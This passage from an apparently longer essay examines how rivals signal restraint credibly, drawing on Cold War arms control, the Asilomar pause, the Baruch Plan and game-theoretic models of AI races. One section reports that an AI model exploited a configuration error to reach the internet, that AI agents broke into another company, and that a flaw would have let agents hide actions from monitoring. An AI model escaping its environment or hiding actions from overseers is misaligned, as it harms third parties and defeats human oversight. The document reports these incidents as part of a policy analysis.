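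Let t be the chance that each player is benign, and let α be how much the first round matters relative to the second. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round in order to cheat in the second gives up α for a chance t of meeting a benign player and winning 2, so it will not pretend if α is larger than 2t. A benign player also has a reason to be careful when t is below one half, but it will risk cooperating in the first round if α is smaller than 2t/(1 − 2t). When t is one third, cooperation in the first round therefore distinguishes benign players from hostile ones only if that round matters at least two thirds as much as the second and at most twice as much.

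Since the upper limit is always higher than the lower one, a suitable concession exists however little the two sides trust each other. Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a way to reassure each other. But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. When t is 0.1, α has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25, and a government would be unlikely to judge the stakes that precisely.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. The players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was benign, and could win up to a dollar in the second round. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were smallest, and nearly 85 per cent when they were largest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were in the middle, as Kydd predicted. But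 when the odds of a benign partner were one in three, these pairs ended up in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes.

Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation, so the result is discouraging. But students playing for a dollar are poor stand-ins for governments. Governments have more time to think and better advice, but they don't know the odds or the other side's payoffs, and may not be sure that the concession took place.

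### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the United Nations General Assembly that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever other countries did. He would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Western governments had long feared a sudden armoured attack across Germany, in which these divisions would have taken part. A Soviet leader planning such an attack would have lost some of his best means of carrying it out, while one who wanted only to defend his country would have lost much less.

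An earlier gesture had been less persuasive. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests, so it gave up little at first by stopping, and American officials dismissed the move as propaganda.

Even the troop cuts did not convince everyone. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, said the Cold War was not over and suggested Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. President Bush's administration spent months reviewing its policy. Many doubters were convinced only later that year, when Soviet troops stayed in their barracks as Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe.

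The sceptics reasonably argued that the Soviet economy could hardly support so large an army. A leader who is short of money may cut his forces whatever his aims are, so the cuts are weaker evidence of those aims. But a shortage of money explains the size of Gorbachev's cuts better than his choice of units. He could have saved money by cutting troops far from the front, but he gave up tank divisions stationed close to it.

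### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for drug resistance, or genes from tumour viruses, might escape from a laboratory. Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed a leading technique the year before and stood to gain a great deal from going ahead. Researchers almost everywhere seem to have kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules graded by risk.

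The letter was evidence of what its signatories believed about the danger. Someone who only wanted to hold competitors back would have been reluctant to stop his own experiments too. Biologists also had little reason to cheat, because they get credit for a result by publishing it, and publication would have revealed the breach. The pause was short and covered only some experiments, so biologists across the field could accept it.

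Commercial rivalry had barely begun. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique during the pause, in November 1974, but Boyer did not help found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts Asilomar with the present on the grounds that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

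### Renouncing biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for use in war and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without waiting for a treaty or a Soviet concession. The United States did stop, but the announcement was weak evidence of restraint. Nixon's advisers considered biological weapons unreliable, and the country could deter an attack with its nuclear weapons, so a president with aggressive plans could have given up the biological ones almost as easily. Such a president could also have pretended to give them up, because the United States kept a defensive programme, and scientists who test vaccines need to grow some of the same germs as scientists who make weapons.

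In 1972 governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its secret weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed as a civilian drug industry, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Officials blamed bad meat until President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

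Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found no weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence made matters worse by feeding Moscow false reports of secret work on such weapons.

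Suppose a restrained leader would announce the end of a programme 80 per cent of the time, and a dishonest one, knowing that nobody can check, 75 per cent of the time. The announcement would raise a laggard's belief that the leader is restrained from 40 per cent to only 42. Soviet officials may have wanted the weapons in any case, since an American withdrawal also gave them a chance to get ahead. But the American announcement gave those who were afraid little reason to feel safer. The Soviet signature on the convention deserved just as little trust, because a cheat could sign as easily as anyone else.

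### The AI developers' pauses of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, agreed within hours, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Agreeing required no sacrifice, so the two companies' later actions are better evidence of their intentions.

Later that month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had also put a quarter of its production engineering projects on hold during a security drive after its AI agents broke into another company, as its president, Greg Brockman, explained in Business Today's *Sam Altman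 warns of AI takeover*. These were real sacrifices, but rivals could learn more from the pause about OpenAI's security than about its intentions. A developer whose model has just got out has reason to stop training regardless of how it plans to use its lead, because it could be the next victim.

Outsiders could check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that would have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

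Anthropic's delay is harder to explain away. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. He said that no incident had forced the decision, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. It had moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer and more secure, and was moving over a hundred more employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

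Anthropic's decision to delay training by six weeks without being forced to is some evidence that it cared about more than winning. But it continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time. Part of the security work was meant to stop thieves from copying its models, which a company that wanted to dominate would also want. Rivals also had to take Amodei's word for when training would otherwise have begun. If the model would not have been ready for training until January anyway, the delay did not set Anthropic back. Rivals also knew that Anthropic could change its mind, since it had dropped an earlier pledge to pause in February.

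### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published a statement by Altman and Brockman. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, but set no figure and expected the limits to "evolve" as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They also wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. A company that wanted to dominate could publish that sentence just as easily, so it is almost no evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

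OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains, and OpenAI treats it as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. A secretive competitor would want to keep this record private because it would help rivals judge how fast the company was moving. But publishing it might also impress investors, and outsiders could not confirm the figures without access to the models.

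Altman and Brockman recalled that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but did not mention the incident that led to it. They complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, a complaint those laboratories could also have made about OpenAI. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* summarises a Washington Post report which noted that both companies had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

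### How rivals read them

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Amodei had made this criticism easier by combining his call for restraint with requests that the United States tighten its controls on chip exports to China and act against Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models. A leader that wanted only to keep its lead would have asked for the same things, so these requests made his call for restraint much weaker evidence of his intentions.

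Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, predicted that no company would slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said in remarks carried by Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). The Global Times and Sputnik, a Russian outlet, are both state media and have their own reasons to say this. But it is a reasonable suspicion for a laggard, and some Americans shared it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed the legislation Amodei proposed in November as "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation and start-ups can't.

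The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* quotes the entrepreneur Brian Roemmele, who saw the September warnings as a sales pitch to investors before a stock-market listing. That explanation fits the November delay less well. Anthropic announced the delay after it had raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on 19 November, so the announcement came too late to increase the price of the shares it sold.

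Rivals might have kept going even if they had fully believed the reassurances. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. With illustrative numbers, three racing laboratories get through the dangerous period of rapid progress in 18 months. A common rule on how much of their resources they put into research would stretch it to 69 months. One laboratory's restraint does not slow the race at all in the model, because each of the others still gains as much from speeding up. A rival that races for commercial leadership needs a different incentive to slow down, because reassurance works on rivals that race out of fear.

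### When a warning looks like a manoeuvre

A developer that slows down usually wants others to do so too, and will tell them about the dangers it has found. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, explains why they may not believe the warning. It describes two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that acts on an exaggerated warning loses ground to the one that sent it, so it has reason to suspect exaggeration.

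One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. The laboratories are so afraid of losing their position that they set too high a risk threshold for acting, so even a compelling warning fails to bring about joint action. The other main result is about selective disclosure. If a laboratory runs twenty tests and shares only the two worst results to make a warning sound more serious, its rival cannot tell this apart from an honest report of two tests that both went badly. The rival therefore learns to discount honest reports as well.

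A warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself, because an exaggeration would then probably be exposed. The biologists behind Berg's 1974 letter were in this position, since its readers worked with the same bacteria and viruses and could judge the risk themselves. A leader in AI finds it harder to give a credible warning the further ahead it gets, because it may be the first to see a danger and no one else has a model in which to look for it.

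This may matter for relations with China. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the September warnings as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think this position could change as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. They add that the industry has not agreed on what counts as a slower pace, and that the science of verifying one is at an early stage.

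Better monitoring can at first make rival firms less likely to stop a dangerous race. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a model of this effect in his newsletter, *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026). In the model, firms that trust each other very little always race to disaster. With somewhat more trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. If each firm can then see fairly quickly whether its rival has stopped, both are tempted to wait for proof before stopping themselves, so neither stops. Stopping becomes safe enough for each firm to keep to it only when detection is faster still.

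### Successors and stronger leaders

Even a believable signal is evidence only about the people who sent it. The laggard in the example now believes there is a 73 per cent chance that the leader is restrained. If there is also a one-in-five chance that a restrained leadership will later be replaced by an unrestrained one, the chance of lasting restraint is only 58 per cent. The laggard needs at least 60 per cent to hold back, so it resumes racing.

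Gorbachev's foreign rivals had good reason to consider that he might be replaced. In August 1991 a group of senior officials, including his defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained him and tried to seize power, but they failed within three days. Had they succeeded, his goodwill would no longer have mattered, although they could not quickly have rebuilt the tank divisions he had disbanded. An AI company's managers and shareholders can also change, as can the government it answers to.

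Leaders who stay in office may also behave differently once nobody can punish them, and by then the laggard has more to lose. If it would lose 40 instead of 10 by being exploited, it would need to be 90 per cent sure that the leader was trustworthy before holding back, and the same concession would no longer be enough. A pause in training does little to prevent any of this, because the chips, researchers and existing models all remain, and a new chief executive could resume training on the first day.

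## Who gives up what first: the Baruch Plan of 1946

A holder that gave up its technology would have to rebuild it before it could threaten its rivals, so it would reassure them more than a holder that only paused. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, formally offered to give them up. Within a week the Soviet Union made its own offer, which would also have left no country with a bomb. The two governments disagreed about inspection and punishment, but most of all about who should give up what first.

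### Stimson's proposal

In July 1945 Stimson hoped the American lead might help bring about political change in the Soviet Union. By September he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he warned that the Soviets would resent any demand for such change, and proposed approaching Moscow directly after talks with the British. Under his proposal, the United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs, provided that none of the three governments would use one unless all three agreed.

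All sides would have stopped work together, and the United States could have taken its bombs out of storage if the deal broke down. But Stimson suggested no way of checking that the Soviets had stopped, and he admitted he was gambling on their good faith. "The only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him," he wrote. He thought the Soviets would need four to twenty years to build a bomb, and that the date mattered less than whether they were willing partners by then.

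That is true of a man who will still need your trust later, but a partner who expects to match your strength in a few years has less to lose by disappointing you. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson, backed him after a cabinet meeting on 21 September. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, called the bomb "the property of the American people" and did not want to give it away without their approval. OSTI cites polls from that month in which about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets with other nations. Truman told Stimson that he agreed with him, but in October he named Britain and Canada as the first partners for talks and left out the Soviet Union.

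### One owner for the dangerous work

Byrnes, by now Secretary of State, had wanted to use the atomic monopoly as leverage. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue that he turned to cooperation because he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and Byrnes soon asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study what controls the United States should seek in the commission. Acheson's committee gave the technical work to five consultants, including Oppenheimer. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, led the group. Their plan appeared in March 1946 as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

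The consultants did not think inspectors could monitor plants that governments ran themselves, since the same plants could serve power stations or bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant able to make bomb material. An inspector who found anyone else doing this work would not have to prove what it was for. Countries could still do research and run power stations with "denatured" fuel. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the consultants were wrong to believe nobody could use this fuel in a bomb.

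The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. Suppose it had eight equal plants, two in each of four countries. A government that seized the two on its soil would reveal its intentions while holding only a quarter of the world's capacity. It would start with no bombs, and while it made some, the other three countries could use the six plants on their soil to do the same. If all eight plants stood in one country, a seizure there would still warn the others, but they would have no plants for making bombs in response. Acheson described the whole scheme as a "warning device", and the United Nations commission took up the idea of dispersal in 1947.

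Dispersal works only if the countries are not already in blocs. If three of the four were allies, the fourth would have two plants against their six. Soviet officials had a similar worry about the authority itself. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, expected any such body to be "in reality, probably… American". Dispersal would also have taken years, and until then every large plant would be in the United States. This gave the Soviets a reason to stay out, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presented it to Americans as a reassurance, because they would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down before dispersal was complete.

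### Putting distrust into the plan

The consultants had not wanted the plan to set out stages. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, they thought it was bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the proposal, and gave way only because Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and was relying on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. The Americans would be the weaker side if they gave up the bomb in one step. Groves asked where the American people would be "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

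The committee suggested four stages of disclosure. The United States would first explain enough theory for other governments to judge the plan. It would hand over most of the remaining science when the authority was set up, industrial methods when the authority began to run plants, and the design of the bomb last. The committee estimated that the first disclosure might cut up to a year from a capable rival's five-year bomb program. The authority would take control of physical assets in a similar order, from mines to plants to explosives. In his covering letter, Acheson declined to say when the United States would stop making bombs.

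### Baruch and Gromyko

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch kept the proposed international authority but left most mining and refining to private firms. He also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed this change. Baruch thought a warning alone was worth little, and he wanted to make the penalty credible by making it automatic. But punishing a great power would mean war, and the other signatories could go to war with or without a Security Council vote. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made this point publicly in September. Giving up the veto would have added little to anyone's power to punish the Soviet Union, but it would have exposed the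 Soviets to hostile votes in a body full of American allies.

Baruch told the commission on 14 June that delegates must choose "between the quick and the dead" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946), but his timetable was more cautious. It began with a survey of uranium and other raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union, and the United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working. Truman wrote to him in July that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm.

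On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would ban atomic weapons, and governments would destroy those they had within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stand. Governments would consider how to ensure that everyone obeyed the ban only once it was in force, according to OSTI's *international control*.

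| Plan and step | Who is exposed | Remedy if the other side stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Baruch 1.** The United States explains the basic theory | United States, slightly | Withhold the rest; it still has its bombs and plants |
| **Baruch 2.** The authority surveys raw materials everywhere | Soviet Union, which reveals its ore and perhaps its facilities | Expel the surveyors, but it cannot take back what they have learned |
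| **Baruch 3.** The authority takes over mines and plants and receives industrial methods | Mainly the Soviet Union, which must halt its own programme while American bombs remain | Soviet Union: restart from behind. United States: seize the plants on its soil and use its bombs as a deterrent |
| **Baruch 4.** The United States disposes of its bombs and the authority spreads its plants | United States, if a rival has hidden a programme | Seize the plants on its soil and rebuild, with more experience than anyone else |
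| **Gromyko 1.** All governments ban atomic weapons | Neither, so far | Leave the treaty |
| **Gromyko 2.** Governments destroy their bombs within three months | United States, the only one that has any | Rebuild from the fuel and plants it keeps, if it learns of a breach in time |
| **Gromyko 3.** Governments negotiate inspection | United States, until it can inspect; then also the Soviet Union, whose sites become known | United States: rebuild. Soviet Union: veto action against it or expel the inspectors |

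Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to negotiate with: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. This secrecy mattered because American war planners had great difficulty finding targets in the Soviet Union, and a survey could have given them some. Several American writers and generals called for an attack on the Soviet programme in these years. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

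Gromyko's order was just as one-sided, though it would not have left the United States helpless. Wu describes a long argument in the commission over what destroying the bombs meant. The Soviets wanted to destroy the weapons but agreed that the nuclear fuel inside them should be kept. The Americans replied that the fuel was the real danger, since anyone who had it could make more weapons. This was a good argument for early inspection, but it also meant that the United States could build new bombs with the fuel it kept. In the meantime, it could lose its counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe.

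### Smaller steps, and things that do not divide

Suppose each side must give up something worth 10 to itself and gains 15 from what the other gives up. A completed exchange leaves both 5 better off. But if the United States gives up everything first, the Soviets do better by giving up nothing in return, because they gain 15 instead of 5, and the Americans lose 10.

Now suppose the two sides trade in ten rounds, with the Americans moving first each time. In each round, each side gives up 1 and gains 1.5. If the Soviets stop in the first round after the American move, they save 1 but lose a net gain of 4.5 from the nine later rounds. The Americans have risked only 1 to find out what the Soviets will do. Schelling illustrated the idea with two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to pay first, but they can pay in small instalments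 and watch each other.

Dividing the exchange into instalments does not solve the problem of the last round. In the tenth and final round, the Soviets would keep their last unit because they have nothing more to gain. The Americans would foresee this and not begin the round. The ninth round would then become the last, and the same reasoning can undo the whole exchange. To prevent this, stopping must have consequences outside the exchange, such as lost trade or harm to the two countries' later dealings.

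In November 1945 Groves and Bush suggested to Byrnes that, as a small first step, the United States voluntarily put its bomb material into a state that would require a period of preparation before use. A rival would then have less reason to fear a sudden attack, while the Americans would lose only some time. Bush also sketched a longer sequence for Byrnes, which began with sharing science, moved on to inspection, and ended with converting American bombs to peaceful use. The State Department amended it so that work on one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. This would have kept a single dispute from holding up everything else, but each side would have had less assurance that the other had done its part.

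A government can give up its bombs one at a time, but if the United States had gone from ten bombs to one, it would still have been the only country with a bomb, so giving up the last would have mattered far more than giving up the first nine. Knowledge is even harder to hand over in stages, because if the Americans had explained how to build a bomb and the Soviets had then broken off, the Americans could not have taken the explanation back. The consultants still proposed to divide it, releasing theory early and bomb design late, and they pointed out that no document could convey the experience of running the plants.

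The Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project published in August 1945, had already shown how hard it is to release only harmless information. Groves supported its publication, partly to set limits on what scientists could discuss in public, and thought it would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. The first American edition mentioned an unforeseen "poisoning" of the reactors at Hanford, where the United States made plutonium, and Groves had the passage cut from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions and found the missing passage, which may have helped their programme.

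### What both sides did during the talks

The United States kept making bombs while Baruch negotiated. The plan allowed this, and *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why. The stockpile was only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, but it passed 100 in 1949. The Soviets could infer little about American intentions from continued production, since even a government that sincerely wanted a deal might keep building until it had one. The Soviets had more reason to object to Groves's secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. Success would have put the United States in a better position if the talks failed, and given it less reason to make them succeed.

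The United States could more easily have avoided the tests at Bikini, an atoll in the Pacific. On 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the American armed forces exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships, and on 25 July they exploded another under water. They had planned the tests months earlier to see how well ships would withstand the bomb, and had invited Soviet observers. *Pravda* commented that the first explosion had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament. Truman had already postponed the tests by six weeks, officially so that members of Congress could attend. A longer delay would have done the navy little harm and removed an obvious reason to doubt him.

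On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also known as the McMahon Act. It forbade officials to exchange information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries, even Britain, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A later treaty could override the act, so Baruch could still make his offer. But other governments could now see that keeping the offer would depend on Congress, where most members seemed to oppose sharing. The fight over the law also took up time that scientists might have spent improving the international plan.

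The Soviets were stealing the information that the Americans were offering to disclose in stages. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, passed them information from the Manhattan Project. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Lilienthal's group was at work. The spying gave Americans a reason to doubt Soviet promises and left the Soviets with less to gain from an agreement. Historians disagree about how much it affected American policy.

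When the commission voted at the end of December, ten members supported a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviets could veto the plan in the Security Council, their abstention was enough to stop it. The talks dragged on until November 1949, two months after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

### Could either side have accepted?

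Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have prevented it. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would not have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to his own bomb, opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and seems not to have feared an arms race much. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

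There is also plenty of evidence that the Americans were reluctant to give up the bomb. Many officials wanted it to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe or to strengthen their hand in negotiations. They were also confident that the American monopoly would last. A joke in wartime Washington held that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Baruch and his advisers supported international control only as long as it required no substantial concession. The historian Shane Maddock has suggested that the plan was an obvious propaganda ploy, though others think Baruch wanted protection in case it failed. In 1974 Barton Bernstein concluded that neither government was ready to take the risks the other required.

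Others see the plan as more of a missed chance. In a 1948 passage quoted in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), Oppenheimer wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the negotiations failed, but not the whole reason. He also blamed American officials for negotiating in United Nations forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, and for advocating openness while keeping their own secrets. Summerscales adds that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal version before Baruch changed it.

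Soviet documents show some movement toward accepting inspection in the autumn of 1946. On 12 October Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But the Wilson Center account casts doubt on whether Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable, since both had good reason to present a respectable alternative to Baruch's plan. The Soviets later accepted periodic visits to declared plants but offered almost no way to find hidden ones.

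For 1946, the evidence favours Zaidi and Dafoe, who can imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, a rough balance of military power, or leaders far more worried about an arms race. They warn, however, that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The evidence is less informative about the approach Bohr wanted in 1944, or about Stimson's proposal, written when the Soviet crash programme was only weeks old.

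They also find it remarkable that the proposals got so far. A plan for an international body to own the world's uranium would have seemed far-fetched a few years earlier, yet a version of it became official American policy. The shock of the bomb and of the war helped, as did the prestige of the atomic scientists. Hard-headed officials who thought the United States would lose its monopoly anyway also supported the idea, but many of them dropped it as soon as it looked likely to require a sacrifice.

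### When the technology is easier to copy or hide

The problem of who gives up what first would arise with any technology that one side has and another fears. A leader in AI that wanted to inspect its rivals before sharing anything would be asking them to disclose their work first, as Baruch did. They would probably answer as Gromyko did, by asking the leader to stop first. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Zaidi and Dafoe draw on, argue that if monitoring reveals enough to reassure one side, it may also reveal enough to endanger the other. This difficulty applies to AI too.

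The remedies of 1946 carry over less well, because they depended on uranium. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Summerscales quotes, observes that no one could make an atomic bomb without uranium, however much they knew. The authority could therefore control the material even as knowledge spread. That control would not have lasted, because by the 1950s prospectors had found far more uranium than the consultants expected.

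Dispersal would not protect anyone if the asset were a trained AI model. A government that seized one of eight uranium plants would have an eighth of the capacity, but a thief who copied one of eight sets of model weights would have the whole model. The original would still be in place, so there might be no warning. Deletion is also hard to verify, because the leader in AI could erase a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few drives. Data centres and chip factories are more like uranium plants. Governments could spread them among countries or shut them down in stages, and outsiders would have some chance of noticing a seizure.

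Zaidi and Dafoe point to other differences. Private companies are building AI, so a government that offered to give it up would be promising something it does not own. The barriers to entry are lower, and more people already have the knowledge. Once a nuclear arsenal is large enough to survive an attack and strike back, more weapons add little to a country's security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. It would therefore be harder to define a balanced distribution, and two sides that reached one might not stay level for long.

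## Sharing technology in return for restraint

The talks of 1946 failed partly because each government wanted the other to take the first risk. A leader can make a more modest offer, keeping its own technology but giving a laggard something useful from the same field as long as the laggard stays out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines when both sides would keep such a bargain without a court to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants and helps countries run them. The paper is a preliminary draft, and no final version seems to have followed, so its exact figures matter less than its reasoning.

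### Two states and a stock of discoveries

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard. Each has a stock of basic AI knowledge, which Stafford and Trager count in discoveries. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ. An accident lowers both states' payoffs by λ, whichever state caused it. Any new discovery at the frontier has a probability θ of being transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner gains τ in every later period, and the loser loses κ.

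Each ordinary discovery is also worth α per period, which goes entirely to the leader if only the leader has the discovery and is split equally if both states have it. After each round of research, the leader can give the laggard all, some or none of its discoveries. The laggard can use shared discoveries without risking an accident, because the leader has already found out what goes wrong.

Without a bargain, the two states usually race, though a laggard that falls too far behind may give up. They can instead agree that the laggard will do no research and the leader will hand over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either breaks the agreement, they return to racing permanently. While the agreement lasts, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets new technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them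 is experimenting.

### Why cash fails and knowledge can work

Suppose the laggard is two discoveries behind, and the leader makes one discovery a year. The laggard thinks racing is worthwhile if it is no more than three behind, but would give up at four. The leader offers to pay the laggard at the end of each year in which the laggard has done no research.

If the laggard stays out for the first year, it will begin the second year three behind. If it stays out again, it will be four behind when the next payment is due, and the leader can withhold it without provoking a race. The laggard would therefore race in the second year. The leader can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay at the end of the first year either, and the laggard races from the start. Paying in advance does not help, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

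Now suppose the leader shares one of its older discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint. The gap grows from two discoveries to three when the leader makes a new one, and returns to two when it shares an old one. If the leader ever stops sharing, the laggard is only three discoveries behind and can still race. That threat is as strong in the tenth year as in the first, so the leader still has a reason to share. The ferry firm lost this kind of leverage over the bridge's owner when it sold its boats.

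Cash can work when discoveries come slowly, because the laggard can expect many payments before it falls too far behind to catch up. Stafford and Trager find some cases in which cash works and sharing knowledge does not. Sharing knowledge works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

### How far behind the laggard can be

If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a bargain is easiest when the laggard is far behind, because the laggard would then drop out even without one. But if these discoveries are worth a lot, a distant laggard will do research for their sake even when it has almost no chance of winning, and the leader may not care enough to stop it.

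In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each discovery yields 0.9 per period. A leader that withholds one keeps an extra 0.45 per period permanently. The laggard then resumes research, causing accidents that reduce the leader's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period, but only until the race ends. If the laggard is too far behind to win, the leader does better by withholding.

A closer laggard might win, so the leader has more reason to share with it. But a laggard that is very close would rather try to win than accept a bargain. In the example, the bargain holds only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard races, and if it is three or more, the leader does not share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

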